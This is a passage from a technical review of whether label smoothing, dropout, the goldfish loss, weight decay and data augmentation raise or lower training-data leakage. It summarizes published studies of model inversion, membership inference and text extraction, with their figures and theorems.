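To compare models of similar accuracy, Struppek and colleagues stopped training early, then ran the attack on 50 people from each dataset. On FaceScrub, the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time against the smoothed model and 89.7% against the hard-label model, so smoothing no longer helped the attacker. On CelebA it still did, with success rates of 76.6% against the smoothed model and 69.4% against the other, but the smoothed model was also almost three points more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the smoothed FaceScrub model had trained for only 4 passes over the data, against 19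 for the hard-label model. Still, much of the extra leakage may come from the model being more accurate. A developer who adopts smoothing for its accuracy gets the extra leakage too, whatever its cause.

### Tighter clusters, and what they reveal

Smoothed targets also change how the network represents images. Just before it computes the logits, the network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each class has its own weights, and its logit depends on how well the embedding matches them. With hard labels, any embedding that puts the true class's logit far enough ahead of the others is good enough, so the embeddings of one person's photographs can be spread widely. With smoothed labels, the true class's logit has to lead every wrong class's by the same amount. Far fewer embeddings meet that requirement, so training packs those of one person's photographs into a tight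 cluster.

Struppek and colleagues found that, compared with hard labels, smoothing reduced the relative distance between photographs of the same person in their FaceScrub models and increased the distance between photographs of different people. *MaxSup* cites several earlier studies that found overly tight clusters, and warns that such clusters reduce variety within a class and make the network less useful for other tasks.

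Smoothing can help an inversion attack even though the model keeps less of what distinguishes one photograph of a person from another. The attack targets what distinguishes the person from everyone else, and smoothing makes that clearer. A successful attack reveals information about the class, so the reconstructed face may look like the person without matching any training photograph. It doesn't establish that a particular photograph was in the training set.

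For the same reason, the generalization gap is a poor predictor of how well model inversion will work. A model could treat a person's training photographs and new photographs exactly alike, so that membership inference fails, and still reveal what the person looks like.

To find which stages of the attack benefit from label smoothing, Struppek and colleagues ran one stage at a time on differently trained FaceScrub models and the other stages on the hard-label model. The table gives the attack's accuracy.

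| Stage that used the other model | Hard labels | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Negative smoothing, α = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 86.1% | 70.2% |
| Optimization | 83.3% | 85.4% | 17.1% |
| Selection | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.9% |

The first two rows are lower because those tests left out the final selection. Struppek and colleagues conclude from the negative-smoothing column that smoothing mostly affects optimization. Ordinary smoothing, however, helped the attack by two to three points in each stage, a small gain given that they ran only one attack on each model. It reduced the distance to the training photographs most during optimization, from 0.81 to 0.75. This fits the toy example, where following the smoothed model's confidence leads closer to the data.

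### Negative smoothing as a defense

The formula also accepts a negative α. With ten classes and α = −0.05, the target is 1.045 for the true class and −0.005 for each wrong class. No model can reach these targets because they are not valid probabilities, so training keeps raising the true class's logit and lowering the others. The resulting model is extremely confident almost everywhere. In the toy example, the attack passed 95% confidence after only 53 steps, at a point just across the border between two classes and far from any training point.

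Struppek and colleagues first trained the face models without smoothing, then gradually made α more negative, because starting with a negative value can make training unstable. As the table of face-recognition results shows, the attack's accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.8% to 26.4%, while the model's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Two earlier defenses did worse on both measures. With MID, which limits how much information about the input reaches the output, the attack's accuracy was 78.0% and the model's was 80.4%. With BiDO, which weakens the dependence between the input and the network's internal features, they were 63.7% and 79.9%.

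Struppek and colleagues also asked human annotators which of the three defenses produced the reconstruction that looked least like the real person. For CelebA, the annotators chose negative smoothing 72% of the time, BiDO 18%, and MID 10%. This matters because the main score comes from another neural network, whose results might not match human judgments of faces.

The loss of accuracy is larger when measured against ordinary label smoothing, which reached 95.1% on CelebA. A developer who chose a negative α instead would give up 11.5 points.

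Calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, also gets worse. The usual measure of calibration error groups a model's answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. On CelebA, negative smoothing raised this error from 0.09 with hard labels to 0.22 because it made the model overconfident. Ordinary smoothing has a reputation for improving calibration, but in this experiment it raised the error even more, to 0.45. A model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by that much, so this one must have been far too unsure of its answers.

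A more serious doubt is that negative smoothing may only hide information about the faces from attacks that follow the model's confidence, without removing it. The gradients suggest that this is what happens. They kept a steady direction from one optimization step to the next on models trained with hard labels or ordinary smoothing, but often turned sideways or reversed on the negatively smoothed model, so the attack kept changing direction.

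Struppek and colleagues tried six modified versions of their attack on the FaceScrub model. The best, which used an ordinary cross-entropy loss, raised the attack's accuracy from 14.3% to 23.6%. The right person was among the evaluator's top five guesses 55.9% of the time, up from 30.9%. Accuracy was still far below the 94.3% for hard labels, but each version changed only one part of the attack. A determined attacker would redesign the whole method, and the researchers suggest an attack that takes the distance to class boundaries into account.

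One existing attack works in roughly that way. It uses only the model's top answer and estimates how far an image is from the border of the target class. On the low-resolution CelebA model, it succeeded 49.0% of the time with hard labels and 48.7% with negative smoothing, so the defense gave little or no protection. Another attack, which uses the model's parameters, also scored about the same against both models, at 71% and 72%. Its reconstructions from the negatively smoothed model were poor and nearly identical to one another, so its score against that model overstates what the attacker learned.

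The paper's tests on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's answer, also suggest that the information is hidden. Against the negatively smoothed FaceScrub model, a standard method for causing any wrong answer succeeded on only 14% of images, compared with 100% for the model trained with hard labels. The same method succeeded on 98.5% of images when it aimed for one particular wrong answer, chosen at random. Causing any wrong answer should be easier, since the chosen one would also count. Struppek and colleagues interpret the 14% as greater robustness, but a better explanation is that the method had no useful gradient to follow.

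The protection also depends on the data the model was first trained on. *Rank Matters* (2024) tested negatively smoothed face-recognition models against a newer inversion attack, using people who were hard to protect. When the model had first trained on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, its confidence in the target person stayed low throughout the attack. When it had first trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, negative smoothing hindered the attack less. The paper's hypothesis is that a model that starts from general photographs has to change its parameters much more to learn faces, which gives negative smoothing more opportunity to shape the model. Developers of face-recognition systems have good reason to start from a model already trained on faces, so the weaker protection may be more common.

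## Does dropout reduce leakage?

Unlike label smoothing, which changes the training targets, dropout changes the network. At each training step, it randomly picks a new set of units, choosing each with a fixed probability called the dropout rate. It sets their outputs to zero and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. After training, every unit normally stays on, so the model always gives the same output for the same input.

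Researchers expected dropout to hide individual records because a network often memorizes an unusual record by tuning a few units to respond together to some quirk in it. With dropout, some of those units are usually off the next time the network trains on that record. Training then favors features represented across many units, which tend to be features that many records share. In the 2020 comparison, however, dropout barely weakened either attack on CIFAR-100, which is one reason to doubt that this effect protects much.

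### Conflicting results on classifiers

The best results for dropout come from Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*. They trained small networks on images, shopping records and other data, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the input and hidden layers. In their main attack, the attacker trained one shadow model and used the three highest probabilities in the target model's output. They assumed the attacker knew about the defense and also trained the shadow model with dropout.

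In the table, precision is the share of records labeled members that really are members, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column can be calculated from these two figures because the test pools held equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Dataset | Dropout | Precision | Recall | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
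| Purchase-100 | no | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Purchase-100 | yes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Dropout did little harm to accuracy. The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on unseen images fell from 22% to 21%, and accuracy rose on more than half of the datasets. But a model that misclassifies 78% of unseen images is badly overfitted, so dropout had an unusually large gap between training and test accuracy to narrow. Raising the dropout rate to 0.75 on Purchase-100 lowered the attack's precision and recall to 0.53, close to guessing, but rates that high also made the model less accurate.

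Dropout did not reduce leakage on a set of newsgroup posts. On MNIST, it raised the recall of a simpler attack, which uses no shadow model and labels a record as a member of the training set if the model's highest probability exceeds a threshold. That alone is weak evidence of more leakage, since an attack can raise its recall just by labeling more records as members.

In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) reached a less favorable conclusion about dropout with an attacker who can read the model's parameters. The attacker looks for features that the model relies on only because of accidents in its training data. For example, one face-recognition model used a pink background to recognize Tony Blair in a training photograph. The attacker estimates which features matter in the general population, compares them with those the model uses in each layer, and treats the differences as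 evidence about what was in the training data.

Across nine datasets, dropout did not significantly change this attack's accuracy in most cases, although it raised the model's accuracy on unseen data for eight of them. The CIFAR models in the main experiments used dropout, and the attack was still right 70.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on CIFAR-100.

The disagreement probably comes partly from what the attacker can see, since Salem and colleagues' attacks used only output probabilities. It also comes from how much overfitting dropout removed. Salem and colleagues found that dropout weakened the attack most where it narrowed the generalization gap most. In Leino and Fredrikson's CIFAR-10 models, dropout narrowed the gap only from 37.8 to 33.2 points, and the network still classified 99.6% of its training images correctly.

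Narrowing the gap further would not remove the risk. Leino and Fredrikson attacked an MNIST model whose training accuracy was only 1.1 points higher than its test accuracy. The rule that labels every correctly classified record a member was right 50.6% of the time, and their best attack was right 57.5% of the time. With a stricter threshold, one version of the attack was right about at least 75% of the records it labeled members.

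### Dropout inside differentially private training

Galinkin (2021), in *The Influence of Dropout on Membership Inference in Differentially Private Models*, found that dropout increased leakage. He trained LeNet-5, a small, old convolutional network, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5, and with and without differential privacy. Dropout raised the membership inference attack's accuracy in all four comparisons.

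| Model | Accuracy on unseen data, without → with dropout | Attack accuracy, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 54.4% → 51.0% | 54.8% → 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, differential privacy | 51.9% → 53.3% | 53.6% → 60.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 97.9% → 94.8% | 58.8% → 64.6% |
| MNIST, differential privacy | 97.6% → 93.5% | 56.7% → 58.6% |

Galinkin's explanation is that dropout makes a model less confident about unfamiliar records, so confidence becomes a better sign of membership. The experiment is too small to establish this. It used one shadow model, whose design differed from the target's. Dropout also lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons, so it was not working as a regularizer in those cases.

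The results for the private models are consistent with the theory. An attack accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2, which the bound of Yeom and colleagues allows at any privacy budget above about 0.18. The guarantee also holds with dropout, because private training still clips the gradients and adds noise to them. Dropout can therefore bring an attack closer to the bound but not past it.

Without that machinery, dropout offers no ceiling at all, because it neither limits nor reliably hides the effect of one record on the parameters.

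Suppose a text classifier has one input unit per word, and only one training record contains a certain surname. If dropout is the only regularizer, the weights attached to the surname's unit change only when the network trains on that record with the unit on. At a dropout rate of 0.5 and 30 passes over the data, the chance that the unit is off every time is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. An attacker who knows the starting weights and can read the final ones will almost certainly see that these weights changed, which could not have happened without the record. Differential privacy with a finite ε doesn't allow an outcome that is possible with a record but impossible without it, so this training procedure has no differential privacy guarantee, even though its steps are random.

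### Why large language models stopped using dropout

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model usually processes most of its training text only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in dropout rates in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The rate was 0.5 when dropout appeared in 2012 and 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, while recent open models such as LLaMA report no dropout. They pretrained BERT and two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted unseen text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance. They did not measure leakage, and their largest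 model is very small by current standards.

The dropout results on CIFAR and shopping data therefore have little bearing on today's pretrained models, most obviously because those models may not use dropout. They are more relevant to fine-tuning, where a developer continues training on a smaller dataset, often for several passes. Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on for that stage.

Training in a single pass does not prevent memorization, because popular texts appear many times in the data. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet et al., 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters pretrained on 83 billion tokens, including 500 book passages that each appeared 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages. Dropout would probably not have solved this, since earlier studies cited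 in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen et al., 2024) found that neither weight decay nor dropout was enough to prevent memorization in language models.

### The goldfish loss

Hans and colleagues propose leaving some tokens out of the loss. Their aim is to prevent extraction, not to improve accuracy, so the method is not a regularizer in the usual sense, but it is closely related to dropout. It works as follows:

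1. The model reads the whole passage and predicts each token from all the tokens before it, as in ordinary training.
2. For each token, a hash function turns the preceding h tokens (13 in most of their experiments) into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens.
3. If the number is below 1/k, the training code leaves that token's prediction out of the loss. With k = 4, this removes about a quarter of the tokens.
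4. The loss is the average over the remaining tokens, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The omitted tokens remain in the model's input as context, but the model is never trained to predict them at those positions. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict them from general patterns in the language, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

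Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. If a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.999, it reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77.4% of the time. If it must guess a third of the tokens, and guesses each correctly with a probability of 0.95, the rate falls to 1.06%. For a run of 16 tokens, the drop is much smaller, from 98.4% to 75.3%.

The hash matters because passages repeat. If the training code chose the omitted tokens afresh each time, as dropout does with units, only one token in 16 would be omitted both times in a passage seen twice, and after 50 repeats the model would have trained on practically every token. A hash of the local context omits the same tokens wherever the passage appears. But the window h must not be too short. With h = 7, a model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and".

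In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss it memorized 84 of them word for word, and with the goldfish loss at k = 4 it memorized none. They then pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 articles that each appeared 50 times. At k = 3 and k = 4, the model's continuations of those articles were about as close to the originals as those of a model that had not been trained on them.

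Benchmark scores barely changed, but the method needs more data. At k = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion.

### Membership inference still works

Hans and colleagues also ran two membership inference attacks on Wikipedia articles. One uses the model's loss. The other divides the logarithm of the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, by the text's size after compression with the program zlib. This corrects for repetitive text, which is easy for any model to predict.

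At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified over 95% of the training articles in the ordinary model and fewer than 10% in the goldfish models with k = 3 or 4. The zlib attack still identified well over 60% at every goldfish setting.

This is unsurprising because the model still trains on most of each article's tokens, so it predicts that article better than one it hasn't seen. Hans and colleagues conclude that goldfish models "should not be trusted to resist membership inference attacks". They also tried to extract text with beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations and so can try several guesses for a missing token. The model with k = 3 resisted a search with 30 candidates, but models that omitted fewer tokens leaked more.

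### Apertus: the goldfish loss at scale

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the goldfish loss to pretrain two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They left only 2% of tokens out of the loss (k = 50), choosing them by hashing the preceding 50 tokens. To test memorization, they added book passages to the training data between 1 and 128 times each, then prompted the models with part of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original.

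The main score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. When the 70-billion-parameter model always output the most probable next token, it scored 0.178 on passages it had not been trained on and 0.188 on passages it had been trained on 128 times.

Those outputs were very repetitive, which alone could lower the score. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which gave more varied text, and the scores stayed at 0.175 and 0.180. Random sampling is a weaker test for memorization, because a randomly chosen word can lead the model away from a passage it has only partly memorized. But the two tests agree despite having different weaknesses.

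It is less clear how much of this is due to the goldfish loss, because the project trained no model of the same size without it. The 8-billion-parameter model of Xu and colleagues reproduced about half of the passages repeated 128 times in its training data, but that data was about 180 times smaller than the project's, so the repeats made up a much larger share of it.

Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all of these failures came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These texts also appear all over the web, with different line breaks and spacing. The added books had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so every 50-token window contained at least one. A web copy with breaks elsewhere produced different hashes and so omitted different tokens. The model could then learn from one copy the tokens omitted from the other. If the omissions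 in the two copies are independent, only one token in 2,500 is missing from both.

The low omission rate also does little to protect short secrets. When 2% of tokens are omitted, a ten-token string such as a phone number has about an 82% chance of having none omitted. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered personal information out of the data separately.

Their memorization tests cover only recitation. Omitting 2% of tokens should interfere with membership inference much less than omitting a quarter or a third, as Hans and colleagues did. Membership inference may still be hard on such a model for other reasons. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, found that one of the better tests identified only 48 of 1,982 research papers when half of the candidates were members. Short forum posts were easier to identify. The study did not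 try attacks that use the model's gradients, internal activations or extra queries, and it measured effects of training that the tests mostly missed.

The goldfish loss also can't undo memorization from earlier training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it, omitting half the tokens from the loss, while continuing to train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. Word-for-word recall fell to about the level for text not used in that training, but rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the omitted tokens in pretraining.

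### Penalizing memorized phrases in fine-tuning

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) studied fine-tuning for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. It counted an example as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 of its tokens, produced the next 20 exactly. Memorization rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before the model performed best on unseen data, so early stopping at the point of best validation performance often comes too late to prevent it.

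The table shows results for two remedies, averaged over six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. The first stops training when, on average, more than 20% of the four- to six-token sequences in the model's output match the training text. The second adds a penalty to the loss when the model assigns a much higher probability to such a sequence than it did before fine-tuning, which requires running the original model alongside the new one.

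| Method | Examples memorized | Shortfall from best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | (reference) |
| Stopping at the 20% score | 8.29% | 7.80% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Penalty on memorized runs | 5.45% | 4.95% |

Slack and Al Moubayed report that the penalty reduces memorization by about 40% relative to their early-stopping rule, but their own averages give 34%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is about 70%. The penalty's advantage over the goldfish loss is small, and on Mistral 7B the goldfish loss did better. All of these figures measure extraction when the model always chooses its most probable token, so they don't show whether an attacker could still tell which examples the model was trained on.

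## Can weight decay be proved to raise leakage?

In experiments on image classifiers, moderate weight decay weakened the attacks that Khalil and colleagues ran but strengthened the learned attack in Kaya and colleagues' experiments. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives the best possible attack on a model simple enough to solve exactly, and finds that stronger weight decay can help the attacker.

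Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features, and training picks the weights that minimize the squared error. Ridge regression adds the L2 penalty to that error. In a neural network, the same penalty makes each training step shrink every weight by a small fraction, hence the name weight decay. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so its weight decay is close to an L2 penalty but not identical.

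### The setting of the theorem

Tan and colleagues assume n training records with D features each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A record's label is a weighted sum of its features plus normal noise with variance σ². The true weights are random and scaled so that the weighted sum has a variance of about 1. The model uses only the first p features, where p is larger than n. The ratio γ = p/n is the number of parameters per training record.

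With more parameters than records, many sets of weights reproduce every training label exactly. Without a penalty, training selects the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. An attacker who knew a record's label could then identify members with certainty, because the error on a member is zero. Tan and colleagues therefore study an attacker who sees the record's features and the model's prediction, but not the label. This attacker also knows the training method, the data distribution and n.

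Their Theorem 4.1 applies when n, p and D are all very large. Over random training sets, the model's prediction for a given record follows a normal curve centered on zero, whether or not the record was in the training set. Only the spread differs. Let s₁ be the standard deviation for a member and s₀ the one for a non-member. When s₁ is larger, the best attack answers "member" if the prediction lies further from zero than a threshold t, where

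t² = s₀² s₁² ln(s₁²/s₀²) / (s₁² − s₀²).

The two curves have the same height at t and −t. The membership advantage of this attack is

advantage = 2[Φ(t/s₀) − Φ(t/s₁)],

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. The theorem then averages this over records. Shrinking both spreads by the same factor leaves the advantage unchanged, so only their ratio matters.

Suppose the standard deviation of the predictions is 1.0 for members and 0.5 for non-members. The threshold is 0.68, which 50% of members and 17% of non-members exceed, for an advantage of about 0.32. If a penalty shrinks the standard deviations to 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.34, which 67% of members and 9% of non-members exceed, and the advantage rises to about 0.58. The penalty moves all the predictions closer to zero, but it shrinks those for non-members by a larger proportion.

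### How the penalty changes the two spreads

In the theorem itself, the penalty has a smaller effect than in this illustration. The formulas for s₀ and s₁ are long, but they simplify when the model uses a small share of the available features, as in the paper's main plots, where n is 1,000 and D is 10 million. They depend on a number h, which measures how strongly the model responds to a single record's label:

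h = γg, where g = [γ − 1 − λ + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2γλ).

Without a penalty, h is infinite, and it falls toward 0 as λ grows. For a typical record, the spreads are

s₀² = (1 + σ²) γg′ / (1 + h)²

s₁² = [s₀² + h²(1 + σ²)] / (1 + h)²,

where g′ is the rate at which g falls as λ rises. The second formula says that the prediction for a training record is a weighted average. The record's own label has weight h/(1 + h), and the prediction that the model would have made without the record has weight 1/(1 + h). (The printed theorem has a slip in one term, with λ²/(λ + h)² where the algebra gives 1/(1 + h)².)

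Dividing the second formula by the first and simplifying gives

s₁²/s₀² = γ + (1 − h)/(1 + h).

As λ rises from zero, this ratio increases from γ − 1 toward γ + 1. The table shows the result for five parameters per training record and σ = 1.

| Penalty λ | Spread for members | Spread for non-members | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Without limit | near 0 | near 0 | 0.41 |

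The illustration and the table both start at an attacker's advantage of 0.32, but no penalty can raise it to 0.58 for this model. Reaching 0.58 would take about three times as many parameters. Adding parameters raises the advantage far more than strengthening the penalty does. At 20 parameters per record, the advantage is 0.61 without a penalty, and the strongest penalty raises it only to 0.62.

Tan and colleagues proved the formulas but showed the rise with λ only in plots and in a simulation with 100 records and 3,000 features. The ratio above proves the rise when the model uses a small share of the features and γ is at least 2. When γ is below 2, the advantage does not rise over the whole range of λ. At γ = 1.5, a penalty of 0.25 makes the two spreads equal and cuts the advantage from 0.17 to zero, and only a stronger penalty raises it again. With fewer parameters than records, the advantage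 can instead fall as the penalty grows, as *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) found for ridge regression with ten records and five features.

### What an attacker with the label can do

Whether the penalty raises or lowers leakage also depends on what the attacker knows. In the same setting, with five parameters per record, an attacker who has the label has a perfect advantage of 1 against the unpenalized model, because that model reproduces its training labels. A penalty stops the model from doing so. As λ grows without limit, this attacker's best advantage falls to about 0.54, still above the 0.41 available to the attacker without the label. The penalty therefore reduces what the stronger attacker learns but increases what the weaker one learns, so the theorem doesn't show that the penalty makes the model leak more overall.

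The attacker without the label is still realistic, because someone who queries a diagnostic model about a patient may not know the diagnosis. The penalty increases leakage to that attacker. But the attack must detect very small differences. At λ = 1,000, almost every prediction is within 0.03 of zero, although the labels have a standard deviation of 1.41. A service that rounded its answers to one decimal place would return zero nearly every time, and the attack would fail.

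The model can learn very little here, because the signal is spread evenly over millions of features and there are far too few records to find it. With γ = 5 and σ = 1, the unpenalized model's average squared error on new records is 2.5, while always predicting zero gives 2.0. A penalty of 4.5 lowers the error to 2.1, so it does count as a regularizer, but the best penalty is infinite. The theorem is therefore a counterexample to the idea that less overfitting always means less leakage, but nobody would deploy the model it describes, since always predicting zero is more accurate.

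### Larger models that are both more accurate and more private

In a sequel, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, an overlapping group (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) changed most of these assumptions. They studied ridge-penalized logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. In their setup, a small group of strong features determines the label, and a long tail of very weak features carries no information about it. The tail lets a large model fit noisy training labels with little harm to its predictions on new records, which is closer to how large networks behave. The attacker knows the record's label.

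The main tool is a general version of the weighted average above. The model's output on a training record has the same distribution as the output it would give if trained without that record, after the loss has pulled that output toward the label. This makes it possible to calculate both the error on new records and the best attacker's advantage.

In this setting, a stronger ridge penalty lowers the advantage but eventually also lowers accuracy. A suitably regularized larger model makes fewer errors than a smaller one at the same level of leakage, and leaks less at the same error rate. However, the penalty has to be adjusted to the model's size. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed λ, the advantage approaches 1 as the number of parameters per record grows without limit, even for an attacker who applies one loss threshold to all records. When λ was chosen for the lowest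 error, larger models still leaked more.

They found the same pattern in neural networks of varying width:

- a two-layer network on the shopping records of Purchase-100
- ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10
- a Transformer, the design behind most language models, translating English sentences into German

Wider networks were more accurate but easier to attack when each network's training stopped at its best accuracy on held-out data. When training stopped at a chosen level of leakage instead, wider networks were still more accurate. Leakage kept growing after the error on new data stopped improving.

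These experiments used early stopping as the regularizer, so they don't test weight decay. The attack compared each record's loss with a threshold, and the reported advantage is an average over all records. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds for every regularizer, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone for privacy.

The two papers agree that extra parameters without enough regularization help the attacker. Their results for the penalty differ because their settings do.

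| | Tan, Mason and colleagues | Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, theory | Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a number | Predict one of two classes | Classify purchases and images, translate |
| Informative features | All, equally | A few | Unknown |
| Attacker has the label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regularizer | Ridge | Ridge | Early stopping |
| More regularization | Raises the advantage | Lowers it | Lowers it |

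### From linear models to deep networks

Neither theorem covers a deep network with weight decay. In both, the features are fixed and the penalty affects only how the model weighs them. In a deep network, weight decay can also change the features, because the network learns them. Part of the linear theory seems to carry over. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) estimates how much a trained network depends on each record by treating the last layer as a linear model. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, its scores identified the records most exposed to the likelihood-ratio attack better than each record's loss or gradient size did. However, the scores don't account for how the earlier layers learn, and the underlying theory is exact only for linear models.

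Direct tests of weight decay in networks mostly find small effects on leakage. On CIFAR-10, *ImpMIA* (2025) reports an attack AUC of 0.81 both with and without a weight decay of 0.0001. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Raising weight decay on these matrices from zero to as much as 0.1 changed the AUC of the best attack by less than 0.01, and barely changed how well the model predicted unseen text. One likely reason is that AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay, so a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1 would shrink them by only about 1%.

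Weight decay seems to reduce overfitting in pretraining, which involves many more steps. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss in one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model forgets more of its training data. A smaller gap weakens the simplest loss attack, but not necessarily better attacks.

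### Weight decay and memorized text in Pythia

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how weight decay acts on individual memorized passages. It uses Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. A passage counted as memorized if the finished model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The sample for each model contained 64 memorized passages, half of which occurred more than five times in the training data and half at most five times, and 64 passages that the model had not memorized.

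At each checkpoint, they simulated one training step and split the resulting change in a passage's loss into contributions from the passage itself, from the other training text and from weight decay. Each contribution is the product of three quantities:

- how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the parameters
- how large the change to the parameters is
- how closely the direction of that change matches the direction that lowers the passage's loss, on a scale from −1 to 1

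A negative value for the last quantity, which they call alignment, means that the update pushes the model toward forgetting the passage.

In the billion-parameter model, weight decay worked against memorization of the frequently repeated passages throughout training, mainly in the lower layers. So did the rest of the training text. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model retains these passages only because they keep recurring in the training data. For the rarer memorized passages, the effect of weight decay fell to about zero in the second half of training.

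Both sources of forgetting in the lower layers weakened as the models grew. In the largest models, weight decay on average slightly lowered the loss on memorized passages instead of raising it. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why larger models memorize more.

This is limited evidence of harm. All the models used the same weight decay of 0.01, so the study compares model sizes, not penalty strengths, and can't show what a large model would have memorized without the penalty. The alignment is also small and shows only the direction of the push. Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues had to leave out momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps, and estimate another part. They warn that both choices could bias the results.

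The study also measures recitation, while both theorems concern membership inference. Weight decay may do little to make a much larger model forget, even if it helped in a small prototype.

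## Do data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization expose training records?

Data augmentation alters an image each time it comes up in training, in a way that should not change its label, for example by shifting it a few pixels, cropping it or flipping it left to right. Augmentation usually narrows the generalization gap, so the overfitting account predicts that it also reduces leakage. Random cropping fits this prediction on CIFAR-10, where it was the only regularizer in the 2020 comparison that improved accuracy and weakened both attacks.

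However, those attacks queried the model with the original image. A model trained on shifted copies has also learned to classify the copies, and an attacker can query it with those too.

### Querying the shifted copies

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack for someone who sees only the model's top answer. The crude rule of Yeom and colleagues, which labels every correctly classified record a member, already works with this little information. The new attack gets more by checking whether the model's answer stays correct when the image moves:

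1. Choose a distance d and make every copy of the image whose horizontal and vertical shifts add up to d pixels. There are 4d of these, so the attacker has 4d + 1 images including the original.
2. Query the target model on each image and note whether the answer is right.
3. Do the same with a shadow model, whose training records the attacker knows.
4. Train a small classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow model's pattern of right and wrong answers, then apply it to the target's pattern.

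The attack does little better than the crude rule against models trained without augmentation. On CIFAR-100 it was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the crude rule and 88.1% for an attack that uses all the model's probabilities.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues then trained models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images with shifts of different sizes. As the shift grew from zero to five pixels, accuracy on unseen images rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the generalization gap narrowed. The attack that uses probabilities became weaker, as the overfitting account predicts, but the attack that queries shifted copies became stronger, even though it uses less of the model's output. Against the model with five-pixel shifts, it did better than the probability attack had done against the model without augmentation, so the model that generalized better was easier to attack.

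This experiment was meant to show a worst case. Developers usually pick shifts at random, but here the network trained on every shifted copy in every pass, so the attacker's queries matched the training images exactly. The attack was strongest when the attacker guessed the shift size d correctly. Guessing it may not be hard, since developers often use a standard shift for images of a given size.

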